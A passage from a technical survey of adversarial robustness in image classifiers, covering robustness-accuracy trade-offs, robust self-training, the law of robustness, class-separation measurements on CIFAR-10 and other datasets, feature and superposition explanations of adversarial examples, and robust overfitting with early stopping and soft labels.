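So the theorem doesn't establish that CIFAR-10 is too small, but the failure it describes resembles one seen on that dataset. A wide residual network trained by Schmidt and colleagues fitted the whole CIFAR-10 training set under attack but had only 47% robust accuracy on test images.

### How correct labels can raise clean error

In the Gaussian model, a lack of data reduces robustness but not clean accuracy. Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020) showed in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* that a lack of data can also reduce clean accuracy. They chose a problem where robustness and accuracy do not conflict given unlimited data, because the output is a noiseless linear function of the input and the attacker's changes never alter the correct output.

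Their example, slightly adapted here so that the extra point is a small perturbation of the original, has three features. The true weights are (1, 0, 1), and the only training input is (0, 0, 1), with output 1. Of the many weight vectors that fit this point, the learner picks the shortest, (0, 0, 1), so it gets the third weight right and leaves the other two at zero.

The attacker may add (0.1, 0.1, −0.1) to any input. Under the true weights this changes the output by 0.1 + 0 − 0.1 = 0, so the perturbed copy (0.1, 0.1, 0.9) also has the correct output 1. To fit both points, the first two weights must add up to 1, and the shortest solution is (½, ½, 1). The first weight has moved closer to its true value, but the second, which was exactly right, is now wrong by ½.

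Whether clean error rises depends on how much each feature varies in the population. Let λ₁ and λ₂ be the average squares of the first two features, and suppose the features are uncorrelated. Then

$$\text{clean error before} = \lambda_1, \qquad \text{clean error after} = \frac{\lambda_1+\lambda_2}{4}$$

With λ₁ = 1, adding a correctly labelled point raises the error from 1 to 2.75 if λ₂ = 10, but lowers it to 0.5 if λ₂ = 1. The error stays the same when λ₂ = 3λ₁.

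The general theorem has the same form. Write v for the part of the missing weights that the perturbed points supply and w for the part that stays unknown, and let Σ be the matrix of average products of the features. Clean error falls by

$$v^\top \Sigma v + 2\,w^\top \Sigma v$$

where a negative value means that it rises. The term vᵀΣv is the benefit of the new information and cannot be negative. The other term can be, because errors that used to be separate may now reinforce each other. In the example v = (½, ½, 0) and w = (½, −½, 0), and the formula gives 2.75 − 4.5 = −1.75.

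The harm arises because the learning method selects for short weight vectors and treats all directions alike, while test error weights each direction by how much the inputs vary along it. Perturbed points can never raise clean error if all directions count equally (Σ is the identity), or if the training data and their perturbed copies together determine every weight. The second condition explains why the harm fades as the data grow. In the proofs under unlimited data, by contrast, the conflict was permanent. Raghunathan and colleagues found that on CIFAR-10, too, the clean accuracy lost to adversarial training shrinks as the training set grows, though the loss may never reach zero.

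### Robust self-training

If the trouble is that the learner measures distance in the wrong way, the remedy is to measure it as the test error does. That requires Σ, which unlabelled inputs can supply. *Robust self-training* (RST), which other researchers had already proposed for improving robustness, uses them in two steps:

1. Train an ordinary model on the labelled data and let it label a large set of unlabelled inputs.
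2. Train a new model on both sets, with a loss on clean inputs and a loss on attacked ones.

For the linear problem, Raghunathan and colleagues assumed unlimited unlabelled inputs. The new weights θ must fit the labelled data exactly and give the same output for an input and its perturbed copies. Among the weights that meet these conditions, RST picks the ones whose predictions on unlabelled inputs are closest to those of the ordinary model:

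$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\big[(x^\top\theta_{\text{std}} - x^\top\theta)^2\big] \;=\; \min_\theta\,(\theta_{\text{std}}-\theta)^\top\Sigma\,(\theta_{\text{std}}-\theta)$$

This distance is the one that governs clean error. The conditions are linear equations, so the weights that satisfy them form a flat surface, and the true weights θ* lie on it. RST moves from θ_std to the nearest point of that surface, so the step it takes is perpendicular to the surface, and Pythagoras' theorem gives

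$$\underbrace{\|\theta_{\text{std}}-\theta^*\|_\Sigma^2}_{\text{clean error, ordinary}} = \|\theta_{\text{std}}-\theta_{\text{rst}}\|_\Sigma^2 + \underbrace{\|\theta_{\text{rst}}-\theta^*\|_\Sigma^2}_{\text{clean error, RST}}$$

The clean error of RST therefore cannot exceed that of the ordinary model. Its robust error equals its clean error, because perturbations do not change its outputs. In the three-feature example, RST still makes the first two weights add up to 1, but it puts most of that total on the first weight, where a mistake adds less to the clean error. The resulting weights are (10/11, 1/11, 1), with a clean error of 0.09, compared with 1 for ordinary training and 2.75 for the shortest robust fit.

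Neural networks have no such guarantee. Raghunathan and colleagues trained WideResNet-28-10 networks on CIFAR-10 plus 500,000 unlabelled images, ten times the size of the labelled training set, with a budget of 8/255. RST with PGD training reached 91.8% clean accuracy and 58.5% robust accuracy under a 20-step gradient attack. Their baseline for PGD training alone, 87.3% and 45.8%, comes from Mądry and colleagues' 2017 work, so some of the improvement may come from differences in training. An ordinarily trained network scored 95.2% on clean images, and ordinary self-training with the same unlabelled images scored 96.4%. RST therefore recovered about half of the clean accuracy lost in PGD training.

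### When more data hurts

Both lines of work suggest collecting more data, but more data can also increase the test loss. Min and colleagues (2020) proved in *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* that the effect depends on the attacker's strength. Against a weak attacker, test performance improves steadily as the training set grows. Against a medium-strength attacker, the test loss can fall, rise and then fall again. Against a strong attacker, more data increases the test loss, except perhaps in a short initial stage.

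An example with a single feature shows how more data can lower clean accuracy. Suppose the feature has mean 0.5 in the direction of the label and standard deviation 1, so a classifier that uses it is right on 69% of clean inputs. Suppose also that adversarial training uses a feature only if its average in the training data exceeds the budget, which is roughly the margin rule of Tsipras and colleagues. With a budget of 0.6, the classifier should drop the feature. But a small sample often overestimates the feature's mean, and then the classifier keeps it, usually with the right sign. Expected clean accuracy is 56% after one example, 57% after ten, 53% after a hundred and 50% after a thousand. As the sample grows, the classifier drops the feature more reliably, which improves its robust accuracy but eventually lowers its clean accuracy. With a budget of 0.1, more data would instead make the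 classifier more likely to use the feature correctly.

Raghunathan and colleagues point out that the strong attacks in this theory are large enough to change the correct answer. Perturbation budgets for images are meant to be too small for that, so the strong-attack regime is probably the least relevant to CIFAR-10.

### The law of robustness

Even with enough data, a network may be too small to fit its training set smoothly. The usual measure of smoothness is the *Lipschitz constant*, Lip(f), the largest ratio between a change in the output of the network f and the length of the input change that caused it. If Lip(f) = L, an attacker who can change the input by at most ε in ℓ2 norm can change the output by at most Lε.

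Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, considered n training examples in d dimensions with partly random labels. Let s² be the variance of that randomness. No predictor can have an expected squared error below s² on new data, so a training error of s² − κ means that the model has memorised some noise. Their theorem states that every model with p parameters that does so satisfies, up to constants and logarithms,

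$$\mathrm{Lip}(f) \;\gtrsim\; \frac{\kappa}{s}\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}$$

Fitting n labels takes about n parameters. Fitting them with a Lipschitz constant that stays bounded takes about nd.

The theorem requires weights of moderate size and outputs that change smoothly with the weights. It also requires *isoperimetry*, which holds when any smooth function of a random input is almost always close to its average. Gaussian data and points spread evenly over a sphere have this property in high dimensions.

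Isoperimetry leads to the law by a counting argument. Suppose the labels are random, +1 or −1, and fix one function with Lipschitz constant L before drawing the data. The function's value is almost always near its average, so it can't be near +1 on many inputs and near −1 on many others. The rarer of the two values has probability at most about exp(−d/L²), and the chance that the function fits all n labels is at most about exp(−nd/L²). A model with p parameters can represent about exp(p) noticeably different functions, ignoring logarithms. For any of them to have a fair chance of fitting the labels, p must be at least about nd/L².

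The rate cannot be improved in general. If the training inputs are well separated, placing a smooth bump of the right height on each one fits every label with a bounded Lipschitz constant. The resulting function takes n(d + 1) numbers to specify.

### The law applied to CIFAR-10

For CIFAR-10, nd is 50,000 × 3,072, or about 154 million. A layer-by-layer count gives about 11.2 million parameters for the usual CIFAR version of ResNet-18 and 46.2 million for WideResNet-34-10. Taken at face value, the law requires about 14 times as many parameters as the ResNet-18 has and about 3 times as many as the WideResNet has.

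The constants matter a great deal, though. Peter (2026), in *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness*, proves a version in which every constant is explicit:

$$\mathrm{Lip}(f) \;\ge\; \frac{\kappa}{512}\sqrt{\frac{nd}{c\,Q}}, \qquad Q = p\,\ln\frac{48WJ}{\kappa} + \ln\frac{16}{\delta}$$

Here c measures how well isoperimetry holds (1 for a suitably scaled Gaussian), W is the diameter of the set of allowed weights, J is the rate at which outputs change with the weights, and δ is the probability that the bound fails. W and J are at least 1 and κ is at most 1, so the logarithm that multiplies p is at least 3.87. The last column below uses these most favourable values, with c = 1.

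| Network | Parameters | nd/p | √(nd/p) | Best case of Peter's lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 11.2 million | 13.7 | 3.7 | 0.004 |
| WideResNet-34-10 | 46.2 million | 3.3 | 1.8 | 0.002 |

A lower bound of 0.004 on the Lipschitz constant excludes nothing of interest. With these constants, the theorem rules out a Lipschitz constant below 1 only for models with fewer than about 150 parameters. Peter did not try to optimise the constants, so the true threshold may be far higher, but the formula does not give it.

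The dimension is just as uncertain. Photographs fill only a small part of the space of possible pixel values, and Bubeck and Sellke hope the law holds with a smaller *effective dimension* in place of the pixel count. They mention estimates slightly above 10 for MNIST and about 40 for ImageNet, but warn that these may not suit their setting. If the effective dimension of CIFAR-10 is below about 220, even the ResNet-18 has more than nd parameters.

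Bubeck and Sellke tried the comparison on MNIST with the networks of Mądry and colleagues. Robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at about 3 million. An effective dimension between 15 and 150 puts nd between 1 and 10 million, which is at least closer to the experimental results than the 60,000 that counting labels would suggest. For ImageNet they estimated 10 to 100 billion parameters, well above the size of robust networks at the time. They call the exercise highly speculative. The law concerns squared error and ℓ2 distance, while the experiments measured classification under ℓ∞ attacks on test images.

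Without isoperimetry, the requirement may be much weaker. In *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, Wu, Huang and Zhang (2022) proved a bound of order √(n/p) for bounded data of any distribution, which leaves open the possibility that about n parameters are enough. They also proved a bound of order n^{1/d} for models of any size. For CIFAR-10, n^{1/d} is 1.004 with the full pixel count and 1.3 with an effective dimension of 40, so this second bound is hardly a constraint.

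The law applies only to models that fit noise, so it doesn't cover models whose training stops before they do. Bubeck and Sellke connect this to experiments in which early stopping improved robustness (a later section discusses the training curves).

### From fitted training points to new points

A network large enough to fit its training set robustly may still be far too small to be robust on new inputs. *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) cites 2022 work by Li, Jin and colleagues that traces the difficulty of robust generalisation to *expressive power*, meaning the range of functions a network of a given size can represent. A small change to Nakkiran's second example produces a gap between the network size needed for robustness on the training set and the size needed for robustness on new inputs.

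The input again consists of random bits, here 50 values of +1 or −1, and one extra coordinate of size ε that reveals the label until an attacker overwrites it. The labels now come from a fixed table, filled in by tossing a coin once for each of the 2⁵⁰ possible bit strings. The attacker cannot flip any of the bits because the budget ε is below 1.

A model can be robust on 50,000 training examples by storing only their strings and labels, which takes about 2.6 million numbers. But it has to represent most of the table to be robust on new examples. A network with p parameters of 32 bits each can represent at most 2^(32p) functions, while there are 2^(2⁵⁰) possible tables. Even if 10% of the answers are allowed to be wrong, almost every table requires about 19 trillion parameters, and each additional input bit doubles that number.

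A larger network alone would not solve this problem, because a learner would have to see most of the strings to fill in the table. Photographs are nothing like a random table, but the example shows that one moderately sized model can have perfect robustness on the training set, perfect clean accuracy and only chance-level robustness on new data.

More and colleagues tried to connect the law of robustness itself to the robust generalisation gap, which Bubeck and Sellke had left as an open problem. They measure the gap as test loss minus training loss, both under attack and both in squared error. If a model with Lipschitz constant L has a clean training loss of s² − κ, an attacker with ℓ2 budget ε can raise its training loss to at most (√(s² − κ) + Lε)². The test loss is at least s² for any model, because of the noise in the labels. So

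$$\text{gap} \;\ge\; s^2 - \big(\sqrt{s^2-\kappa} + L\varepsilon\big)^2$$

With s² = 0.25, a clean training loss of 0.01 and Lε = 0.1, the gap is at least 0.21. The guaranteed gap grows as the model becomes smoother, because a smooth model keeps its loss low on the training points under attack but cannot do equally well on new ones. A rough model that memorises noise does badly under attack even on its training points, which can hide the gap.

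They then asked what such a gap implies about L. For the class of all bounded functions with a given Lipschitz constant, their bound on L has the same order, n^{1/d}, as the size-free bound of Wu, Huang and Zhang. For functions with small robust loss, the bound also depends on the attack budget and on a term √(r/n), where r is an upper limit on the average squared robust loss. Neither bound involves the number of parameters, which enters only through an added assumption such as isoperimetry. The refined bound is informative only if κ exceeds a constant times n^{−1/d}. For CIFAR-10 with its full pixel count, n^{−1/d} is 0.996 and κ is at most 1. The paper therefore does not yet give a usable number for images, although it makes the link between the gap and L explicit.

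### Stability bounds

None of these results accounts for how long training lasts, but *stability* bounds do. They are based on how much the trained weights would change if one training example were replaced. If the weights would change very little, the model cannot depend much on any particular example, so its training and test losses must be close.

Hosseini, Cao and Sayed (2025), in *Stability and Generalization of Adversarial Diffusion Training*, derived such a bound for convex losses and several computers that train together. For one computer with n examples, T steps of size μ and budget ε, it reduces to an earlier result of Xiao and colleagues:

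$$|\text{expected robust gap}| \;\le\; 2A\,\mu T\Big(B\,\varepsilon + \frac{A}{n}\Big)$$

A limits how fast the loss changes with the weights, and B limits how fast its gradient changes with the input. The proof compares two training runs whose data differ in one example. Each step uses that example with probability 1/n, and when it does, the weights can move apart by up to 2μA. In ordinary training with a small enough step size, the other steps do not increase the distance. In adversarial training, the worst perturbation of the same example may differ between the two runs, which can increase the distance by up to 2μBε at every step. The bound is the total after T steps multiplied by A.

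More data shrinks the term A/n but does not change Bε. Both terms grow with training time, while the optimisation error falls roughly as 1/(μT), so Hosseini and colleagues recommend stopping early. In their experiments with logistic regression on artificial data, the robust gap grew with both the budget and the number of steps. However, the two terms give only an upper limit on the gap, so they do not prove that longer training must widen it, and the result may not apply to deep networks, whose losses are not convex.

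## Measurements of whether image data force a trade-off

The distances between differently labelled images partly determine whether robustness must reduce accuracy on photographs. If two such images are at most 2ε apart, an attacker who can shift each by up to ε can move both to their midpoint, and every classifier will then mislabel at least one of them.

### The distance between classes

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured these distances in four data sets: MNIST, CIFAR-10, SVHN (photographed house-number digits) and Restricted ImageNet (nine broad groups of ImageNet classes, such as dogs and birds). For every training and test image, they found the closest training image with a different label. Distance is the largest difference in any single pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1.

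| Data set | Usual budget ε | 2ε | Smallest distance, training to training | Smallest distance, test to training | Clean accuracy lost to PGD-AT (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.03 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 10.3 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.110 | 4.2 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.180 | 0.224 | 3.1 |

Every distance exceeds 2ε. The closest pair of differently labelled images in the CIFAR-10 training set would conflict only at a budget of 0.106, or about 27/255. The figures for SVHN and Restricted ImageNet exclude a few images, such as one that appears twice in the SVHN training set, labelled once as a one and once as a five.

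The accuracy losses in the last column, measured on the paper's own trained networks (the larger of two for MNIST), do not track the distances between classes. MNIST and CIFAR-10 are about equally well separated relative to the perturbation budget, yet adversarial training lowers accuracy by almost nothing on MNIST and by ten points on CIFAR-10. SVHN has the smallest separation relative to the budget but loses less than half as much accuracy as CIFAR-10.

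Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, developed a more general test that, in effect, pairs off as many conflicting images from two classes as possible. Each pair forces at least one error. Yang and colleagues report that the resulting lower limit on robust error is zero at typical budgets. *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification with a Test-time Attacker* (2023) extends the calculation to all ten classes of CIFAR-10, with ℓ2 budgets. The upper bound on the lowest achievable error does not rise sharply until the budget reaches about 4.5, but the best model with proven robustness already fails on 60% of images at a budget of 1. Conflicts between images therefore cannot account for most of its errors.

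### Why separation implies a robust classifier

Yang and colleagues call data *r-separated* if any two points from different classes are at least 2r apart. They proved that some classifier is then perfectly accurate and robust on those points. The classifier measures how far an input is from the nearest point of each class and picks the closest class. The argument goes as follows:

1. An unaltered image is at distance 0 from its own class and at least 2r from every other class.
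2. The attacker moves the image by at most ε, which can change its distance to any class by at most ε.
3. The attacked image is therefore at most ε from its own class and at least 2r − ε from every other.
4. If ε is smaller than r, its own class is still the closest, and the answer is correct.

An attacked CIFAR-10 training image stays within 0.031 of its own class and at least 0.181 from any other. The classifier is also smooth, since each output has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/r if the classifier divides the image's distance to each class by r.

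This classifier requires the labels of the points in advance, including those in the test set. To check that an ordinary network could represent something similar, Yang and colleagues trained networks on the training and test images together. Their CIFAR-10 network, a WideResNet-40-10, reached 100% clean accuracy and 99.99% robust accuracy, presumably under PGD-10, the attack in their main experiments. So a network of this size can fit all 60,000 images robustly, at least against that attack.

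### What separation leaves open

A control experiment by Yang and colleagues shows that being able to fit known images is a weak requirement. They assigned the labels at random and measured the distances again. On CIFAR-10 the smallest distance fell to 0.098, still above the required 0.062, and MNIST also passed. The existence argument therefore implies that a perfectly robust classifier exists even for random labels, which nobody could predict for new images.

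Separation in a sample also does not imply separation in the population, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge. They point out that the classes overlap in the problem of Tsipras and colleagues, where robustness provably reduces accuracy, because its features are normally distributed. But a sample from that problem would pass the same test. With the numbers used earlier (10,000 weak features and a budget of 0.06), the closest differently labelled pair among 50,000 examples would be about 4.4 apart, or more than 30 times 2ε, because two random points in so many dimensions almost always differ a lot in at least one coordinate. Large distances between sampled images therefore do not rule out the kind of conflict that Tsipras and colleagues described.

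Even if the classes are separated in the population, the robust classifier may be impossible to learn, as with the coin-toss table in the previous section. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) proves this for a similar family of problems, in which a classifier with perfect clean accuracy is easy to learn but every learning algorithm averages below 51% robust accuracy.

Ambiguous labels are a further difficulty. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) compares the CIFAR-10 test labels with labels from many people, and finds some images that are wrongly labelled and others that people struggle to recognise. If a blurred animal could be a cat or a dog, the data set still records only one answer, so the distance check sees no conflict. On new images of this kind every classifier will sometimes be wrong, and overlapping classes are exactly what the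 pessimistic proofs need. (A later section covers what happens when networks memorise such images.)

### Smoothness and dropout in trained networks

Since a smooth robust classifier exists for the benchmark images, Yang and colleagues asked whether trained networks are smooth. They estimated the Lipschitz constant within the perturbation budget around each test image and averaged the estimates. A lower average indicates a smoother network, but the average also depends on the scale of the logits, which does not affect the network's decisions.

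The table gives some of their CIFAR-10 results. Gradient regularisation penalises large gradients of the loss with respect to the input. TRADES, which a later section describes in full, adds a penalty, weighted by β, for differences between the outputs for clean and attacked copies of an image. Dropout switches off randomly chosen units during training, here 20% of them, so that the network relies less on any one unit.

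| Training on CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy, PGD-10 (%) | Robust generalisation gap (points) | Local Lipschitz figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.81 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 425.7 |
| Gradient regularisation | 80.74 | 21.32 | 3.94 | 28.5 |
| PGD-AT | 83.51 | 43.51 | 49.94 | 26.2 |
| PGD-AT with dropout | 85.20 | 43.07 | 44.05 | 31.6 |
| TRADES, β = 6 | 84.46 | 48.58 | 42.65 | 13.1 |
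| TRADES, β = 6, with dropout | 84.69 | 52.32 | 26.49 | 8.1 |

The robust networks are far smoother than the ordinary one, but smoothness alone does not explain their robustness. Gradient regularisation produces a network almost as smooth as PGD-AT's, but with half the robust accuracy.

The PGD-AT network correctly classifies 99.8% of clean training images and about 93% of attacked ones, close to the accurate and robust solution that the existence argument implies for those images. On test images, its accuracy is 83.5% clean and 43.5% under attack. At least in this experiment, clean accuracy falls because the network generalises poorly, not because it fails to fit the training data.

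Yang and colleagues therefore tried dropout, a standard remedy for poor generalisation. On SVHN, with half the units switched off, it helped every robust method. PGD-AT rose from 91.7% to 93.1% clean accuracy and from 54.2% to 57.9% robust accuracy, while its robust gap shrank from 25.7 to 6.5 points. On CIFAR-10, dropout made the TRADES network smoother and more robust, but the PGD-AT network became less smooth and gained no robustness. Its gap narrowed only because it fitted the attacked training images less well. Each figure comes from a single run, so differences of a point or less mean little. The best clean accuracy of any robust network with dropout on CIFAR-10 was 86.4%, still more than seven points below ordinary training.

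Yang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off comes from current training methods and is not intrinsic. Their measurements show that conflicts between known images don't force the trade-off, but their stronger claim that new images don't force it either is an extrapolation.

### Training sets with only robust or non-robust features

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) examines the patterns a network uses, which distances between images don't show. It defines a *feature* as any function that turns an image into a number. A feature is useful if it correlates with the label, and robust if some of that correlation remains after the worst change within the budget. A useful feature that an attacker can reverse is *non-robust*.

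"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" used an adversarially trained ResNet-50 to build a training set of robust features. For each CIFAR-10 training image, the paper took an unrelated image, altered it until it matched the original's activations in the network's last hidden layer, and gave it the original's label. The altered image therefore kept the patterns that the robust network used, while any others came from the unrelated image and had no systematic link to the label. Repeating the procedure with an ordinary network produced a set of mainly non-robust features. The paper then trained new networks on each set in the ordinary way and tested them on normal CIFAR-10 images, both clean and under ℓ2 attacks.

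| Training | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy, ℓ2 budget 0.25 (%) | Robust accuracy, ℓ2 budget 0.5 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, original images | 95.25 | 4.49 | 0.0 |
| Adversarial training, original images | 90.83 | 82.48 | 70.90 |
| Ordinary training, robust features | 85.40 | 48.20 | 21.85 |
| Ordinary training, non-robust features | 87.68 | 0.82 | 0.0 |

Changing the images alone raised robust accuracy from 4.5% to 48% at the smaller budget, without any attacks during the new network's training. Ilyas and colleagues tried up to 2,500 PGD steps and a different attack loss, and accuracy fell by no more than two points.

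Their other, more surprising experiment altered each training image slightly until an ordinary network assigned it to another class, then labelled it with that class. To a person, nearly every image in this training set looks mislabelled. Yet a new network trained on it classified 63.3% of normal test images correctly when the target classes were random. Accuracy was still 43.7% when each class always became the next one in the list, so that the visible content consistently pointed to the wrong answer. When they used an adversarially trained network to make the changes, accuracy dropped to 25.2% and 5.8%, respectively. The small changes that fool ordinary networks must therefore contain patterns that help classify real images.

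These patterns do not explain every adversarial example. Ilyas and colleagues note that Nakkiran built attacks from which a new network learns nothing useful. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases "adversarial bugs", meaning weaknesses specific to one set of weights.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, questioned whether the non-robust patterns are useful in general. They trained networks on similar data sets without labels, for example by having them restore noisy or partly hidden images, and then fitted a linear classifier to the learned features. In the worst case on CIFAR-10, robust features kept 79% of the accuracy obtained from normal images, and non-robust features only 31%. Even networks trained with labels on the robust set showed limited robustness to AutoAttack with an ℓ∞ budget. This weakens the claim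 that robust data are enough for a robust network, though Ilyas and colleagues made their robust set with a network trained against ℓ2 attacks.

The experiments do not show whether non-robust features contain information that robust ones lack, which is what matters for clean accuracy. A network can reach 87.68% with mostly non-robust features even if the robust features in the same images would have been enough. Ilyas and colleagues themselves give an example with two features in which ordinary training relies on the non-robust one, although a classifier that ignores it is perfectly accurate and robust.

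### Superposition

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) offers a newer explanation, based on how networks store information. It uses "feature" for a direction in a network's internal activations that represents a concept. A layer with 500 dimensions has room for only 500 mutually perpendicular directions. If it represents more features than that, some directions must overlap, which is called *superposition*. Activating one feature then also slightly changes the activation of others.

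Suppose a feature overlaps by 0.1 with each of 100 others. An ordinary image that activates three of the others at strength 1 shifts the first feature's reading by 0.3. An attacker who raises all 100 by 0.05 shifts it by 0.5. Networks can tolerate the overlap because ordinary images activate few features at once, but an attacker can combine many small effects.

Gorton and Lewis tested the idea in a small model that compresses 100 features into 20 units and reconstructs them. They controlled the amount of superposition by changing how often features were active. More superposition generally made the model easier to attack, except when features formed opposite pairs. Adversarial training reduced superposition.

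They had only indirect evidence for real networks. They trained *sparse autoencoders*, which approximate a layer's activations using a few items from a large dictionary, on ResNet-18 networks for ImageNet. The autoencoders reconstructed the activations of robust networks more accurately, which suggests less superposition. But a network that had simply stopped using non-robust patterns would also have less to store, so the account of Ilyas and colleagues could predict the same result.

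Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, derived the best attack for a linear network that squeezes its classes through a narrow layer. The attack changes the inputs for class i in proportion to

$$|\,w_i \cdot (w_k - w_j)\,|$$

where the w's are the class directions, j is the true class and k the target. Without overlap, only the inputs for j and k would change. With overlap, the attacker also gains from changing the inputs for unrelated classes. Perturbations found by PGD pointed almost exactly the predicted way, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 means the same direction. This close match is unsurprising, since PGD follows the gradient and the formula is exact for any linear network. The involvement of unrelated classes is what implicates superposition.

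### Which account predicts a lasting loss

Gorton and Lewis argue that the trade-off is unavoidable if superposition is the main cause. Superposition lets a network act like a much larger one, and a robust network has to give up part of that advantage. This limit applies to a network of a given size. A wide enough network could give every feature its own direction, so the loss of clean accuracy should shrink as networks grow. Under Ilyas and colleagues' account, a larger network would not help if non-robust features hold information that robust ones lack. If they hold no such extra information, there need be no lasting loss of accuracy at any size.

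Most of the evidence fits both explanations. The relabelling experiment seems to support the explanation based on patterns in the data, but Gorton and Lewis reply that the attacks contain overlapping combinations of useful features, which a second network can learn from. This requires different networks to develop similar overlaps, and Stevinson and colleagues found that they can. In their artificial task, the share of attacks that also fooled a second network rose from 5% to 98% as the two networks' feature directions became more alike.

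That task also provides the clearest evidence that superposition alone can cause vulnerability. Each input value counts towards exactly one class, and the correct answer is the class with the largest total, so there are no brittle clues to exploit. Stevinson and colleagues recomputed the correct answer after every attack and counted only attacks that left it unchanged, and many still succeeded. They conclude that superposition is sufficient but not necessary for vulnerability, and that it complements explanations based on the data.

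How much superposition contributes in photographs is unknown. A direct test would change the superposition in an image classifier while keeping its training images the same, but Gorton and Lewis know of no way to do this in real networks. Making a network wider is the closest substitute, but width also affects how well the network fits its training data and generalises.

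## Training-curve experiments on overfitting to attacked examples

Robust overfitting, the late decline in robust test accuracy, distinguishes adversarial training from ordinary training, where extra passes over the training set rarely lower test accuracy. Researchers therefore often train ordinary models for as long as they can.

### Robust overfitting and early stopping

Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, named the effect and measured it on four data sets. On CIFAR-10 they ran PGD-AT with a budget of 8/255 and a common schedule for the *learning rate*, which sets how far the weights move at each update. The schedule cuts the rate sharply after 100 *epochs* (passes over the training set) and again after 150. Shortly after the first cut, robust error on test images fell to 43.2%. It then rose to 51.4% by the end of training, while robust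 error on the training images kept falling.

| Data set and ℓ∞ budget | Lowest robust test error (%) | Final robust test error (%) | Rise (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, 8/255 | 39.0 | 45.6 | 6.6 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 43.2 | 51.4 | 8.2 |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 71.9 | 78.6 | 6.7 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 62.7 | 85.5 | 22.8 |

The errors were measured under PGD attacks, and the final ones are averages over the last five epochs. The ImageNet average is the least certain because its error varied by about nine points over those epochs.

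The obvious remedy is *early stopping*, which keeps the checkpoint with the best robust accuracy instead of the last one. It was enough to remove the apparent advantage of TRADES, which penalises differences between clean and attacked outputs. TRADES had a reported robust error of 43.4%, while early-stopped PGD-AT reached 42.3% with the same architecture and the same 20-step attack. When Rice and colleagues ran TRADES to the end of its schedule, its error rose from 44.1% to 50.6%, so the published result had depended on early stopping too. They concluded that early stopping could match virtually all the gains reported for newer algorithms over PGD-AT.

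They had chosen these checkpoints using test images, which could have understated the error. But when they chose a smaller network's checkpoint using 1,000 held-out training images, its robust test error was 46.9%, compared with 46.7% for the checkpoint that did best on the test images. None of the standard remedies for overfitting did as well as early stopping by the end of training. The error was at least 53% with penalties on large weights, 48.8% with masking part of each image (*cutout*), and 49.1% with blending pairs of images and their labels (*mixup*). Only combining early stopping with extra unlabelled images gave a clear improvement, reducing the error to 40.2%.

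These comparisons are outdated. Later papers usually report both the best and the final checkpoint, so a new method has to beat an early-stopped baseline.

Early stopping lowers clean accuracy. In a later replication in *Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023), a PreActResNet-18 (a ResNet-18 with its layers in a slightly different order) had 81.61% clean accuracy and 47.51% accuracy under AutoAttack at its best checkpoint, and 84.67% and 42.31% at the end of training. The boundary error, the share of images that the network classifies correctly until AutoAttack alters them, therefore rose from 34.1% to 42.4%.

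### Memorised labels

Training labels are normally *one-hot*, meaning they give the recorded class a probability of 1 and every other class 0. Dong, Xu and colleagues (2021) argue in *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* that a probability of 1 is too high for some attacked images. If a photograph of a cat already lies near the boundary between cats and dogs, an attack can push it to a point where a good classifier would give both classes substantial probability. The one-hot label still trains the network to give "cat" a probability of 1, and late in training the network can do so only by memorising the image.

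Networks have enough capacity to memorise attacked examples. When Dong and colleagues replaced every CIFAR-10 label with a random one, a WideResNet-28-10 trained with TRADES still fitted nearly all the attacked training images. PGD-AT failed to converge on the same labels, apparently because its gradients were too unstable early in training.

Two observations support their explanation of robust overfitting. First, the overfitting does not occur at small perturbation budgets, where a one-hot label is more reasonable. Second, mostly the same images are hard for two networks trained from different random starts. The rank correlation between the networks' losses on attacked training images was 0.85, so about 92% of image pairs were in the same order for both. This shows that difficulty is mostly a property of the data, but it does not show that the labels of the hard images cause the overfitting.

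A more direct test is to soften the labels. *Temporal ensembling* keeps a running average of the network's predictions for each training image and penalises departures from it. After each epoch, the average for image i becomes

$$p_i \leftarrow \eta\,p_i + (1-\eta)\,f_\theta(x_i)$$

where f_θ(x_i) is the vector of predicted probabilities and η is 0.9. The loss on the attacked copy x′ is then

$$\mathrm{CE}(x'_i,y_i) + w\,\|f_\theta(x'_i)-\hat p_i\|_2^2$$

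where p̂ is the average rescaled to sum to 1, and w rises to 30. The penalty comes into force near the first learning-rate cut, as *Boundary Adversarial Examples Against Adversarial Overfitting* (2022) points out.

Suppose there are two classes and the running average is (0.6, 0.4). If the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 on the attacked copy, cross-entropy is 0.11 and the penalty is 5.4. At a probability of 0.6, cross-entropy rises to 0.51 but the penalty is zero, so the total loss is much lower for the less confident prediction.

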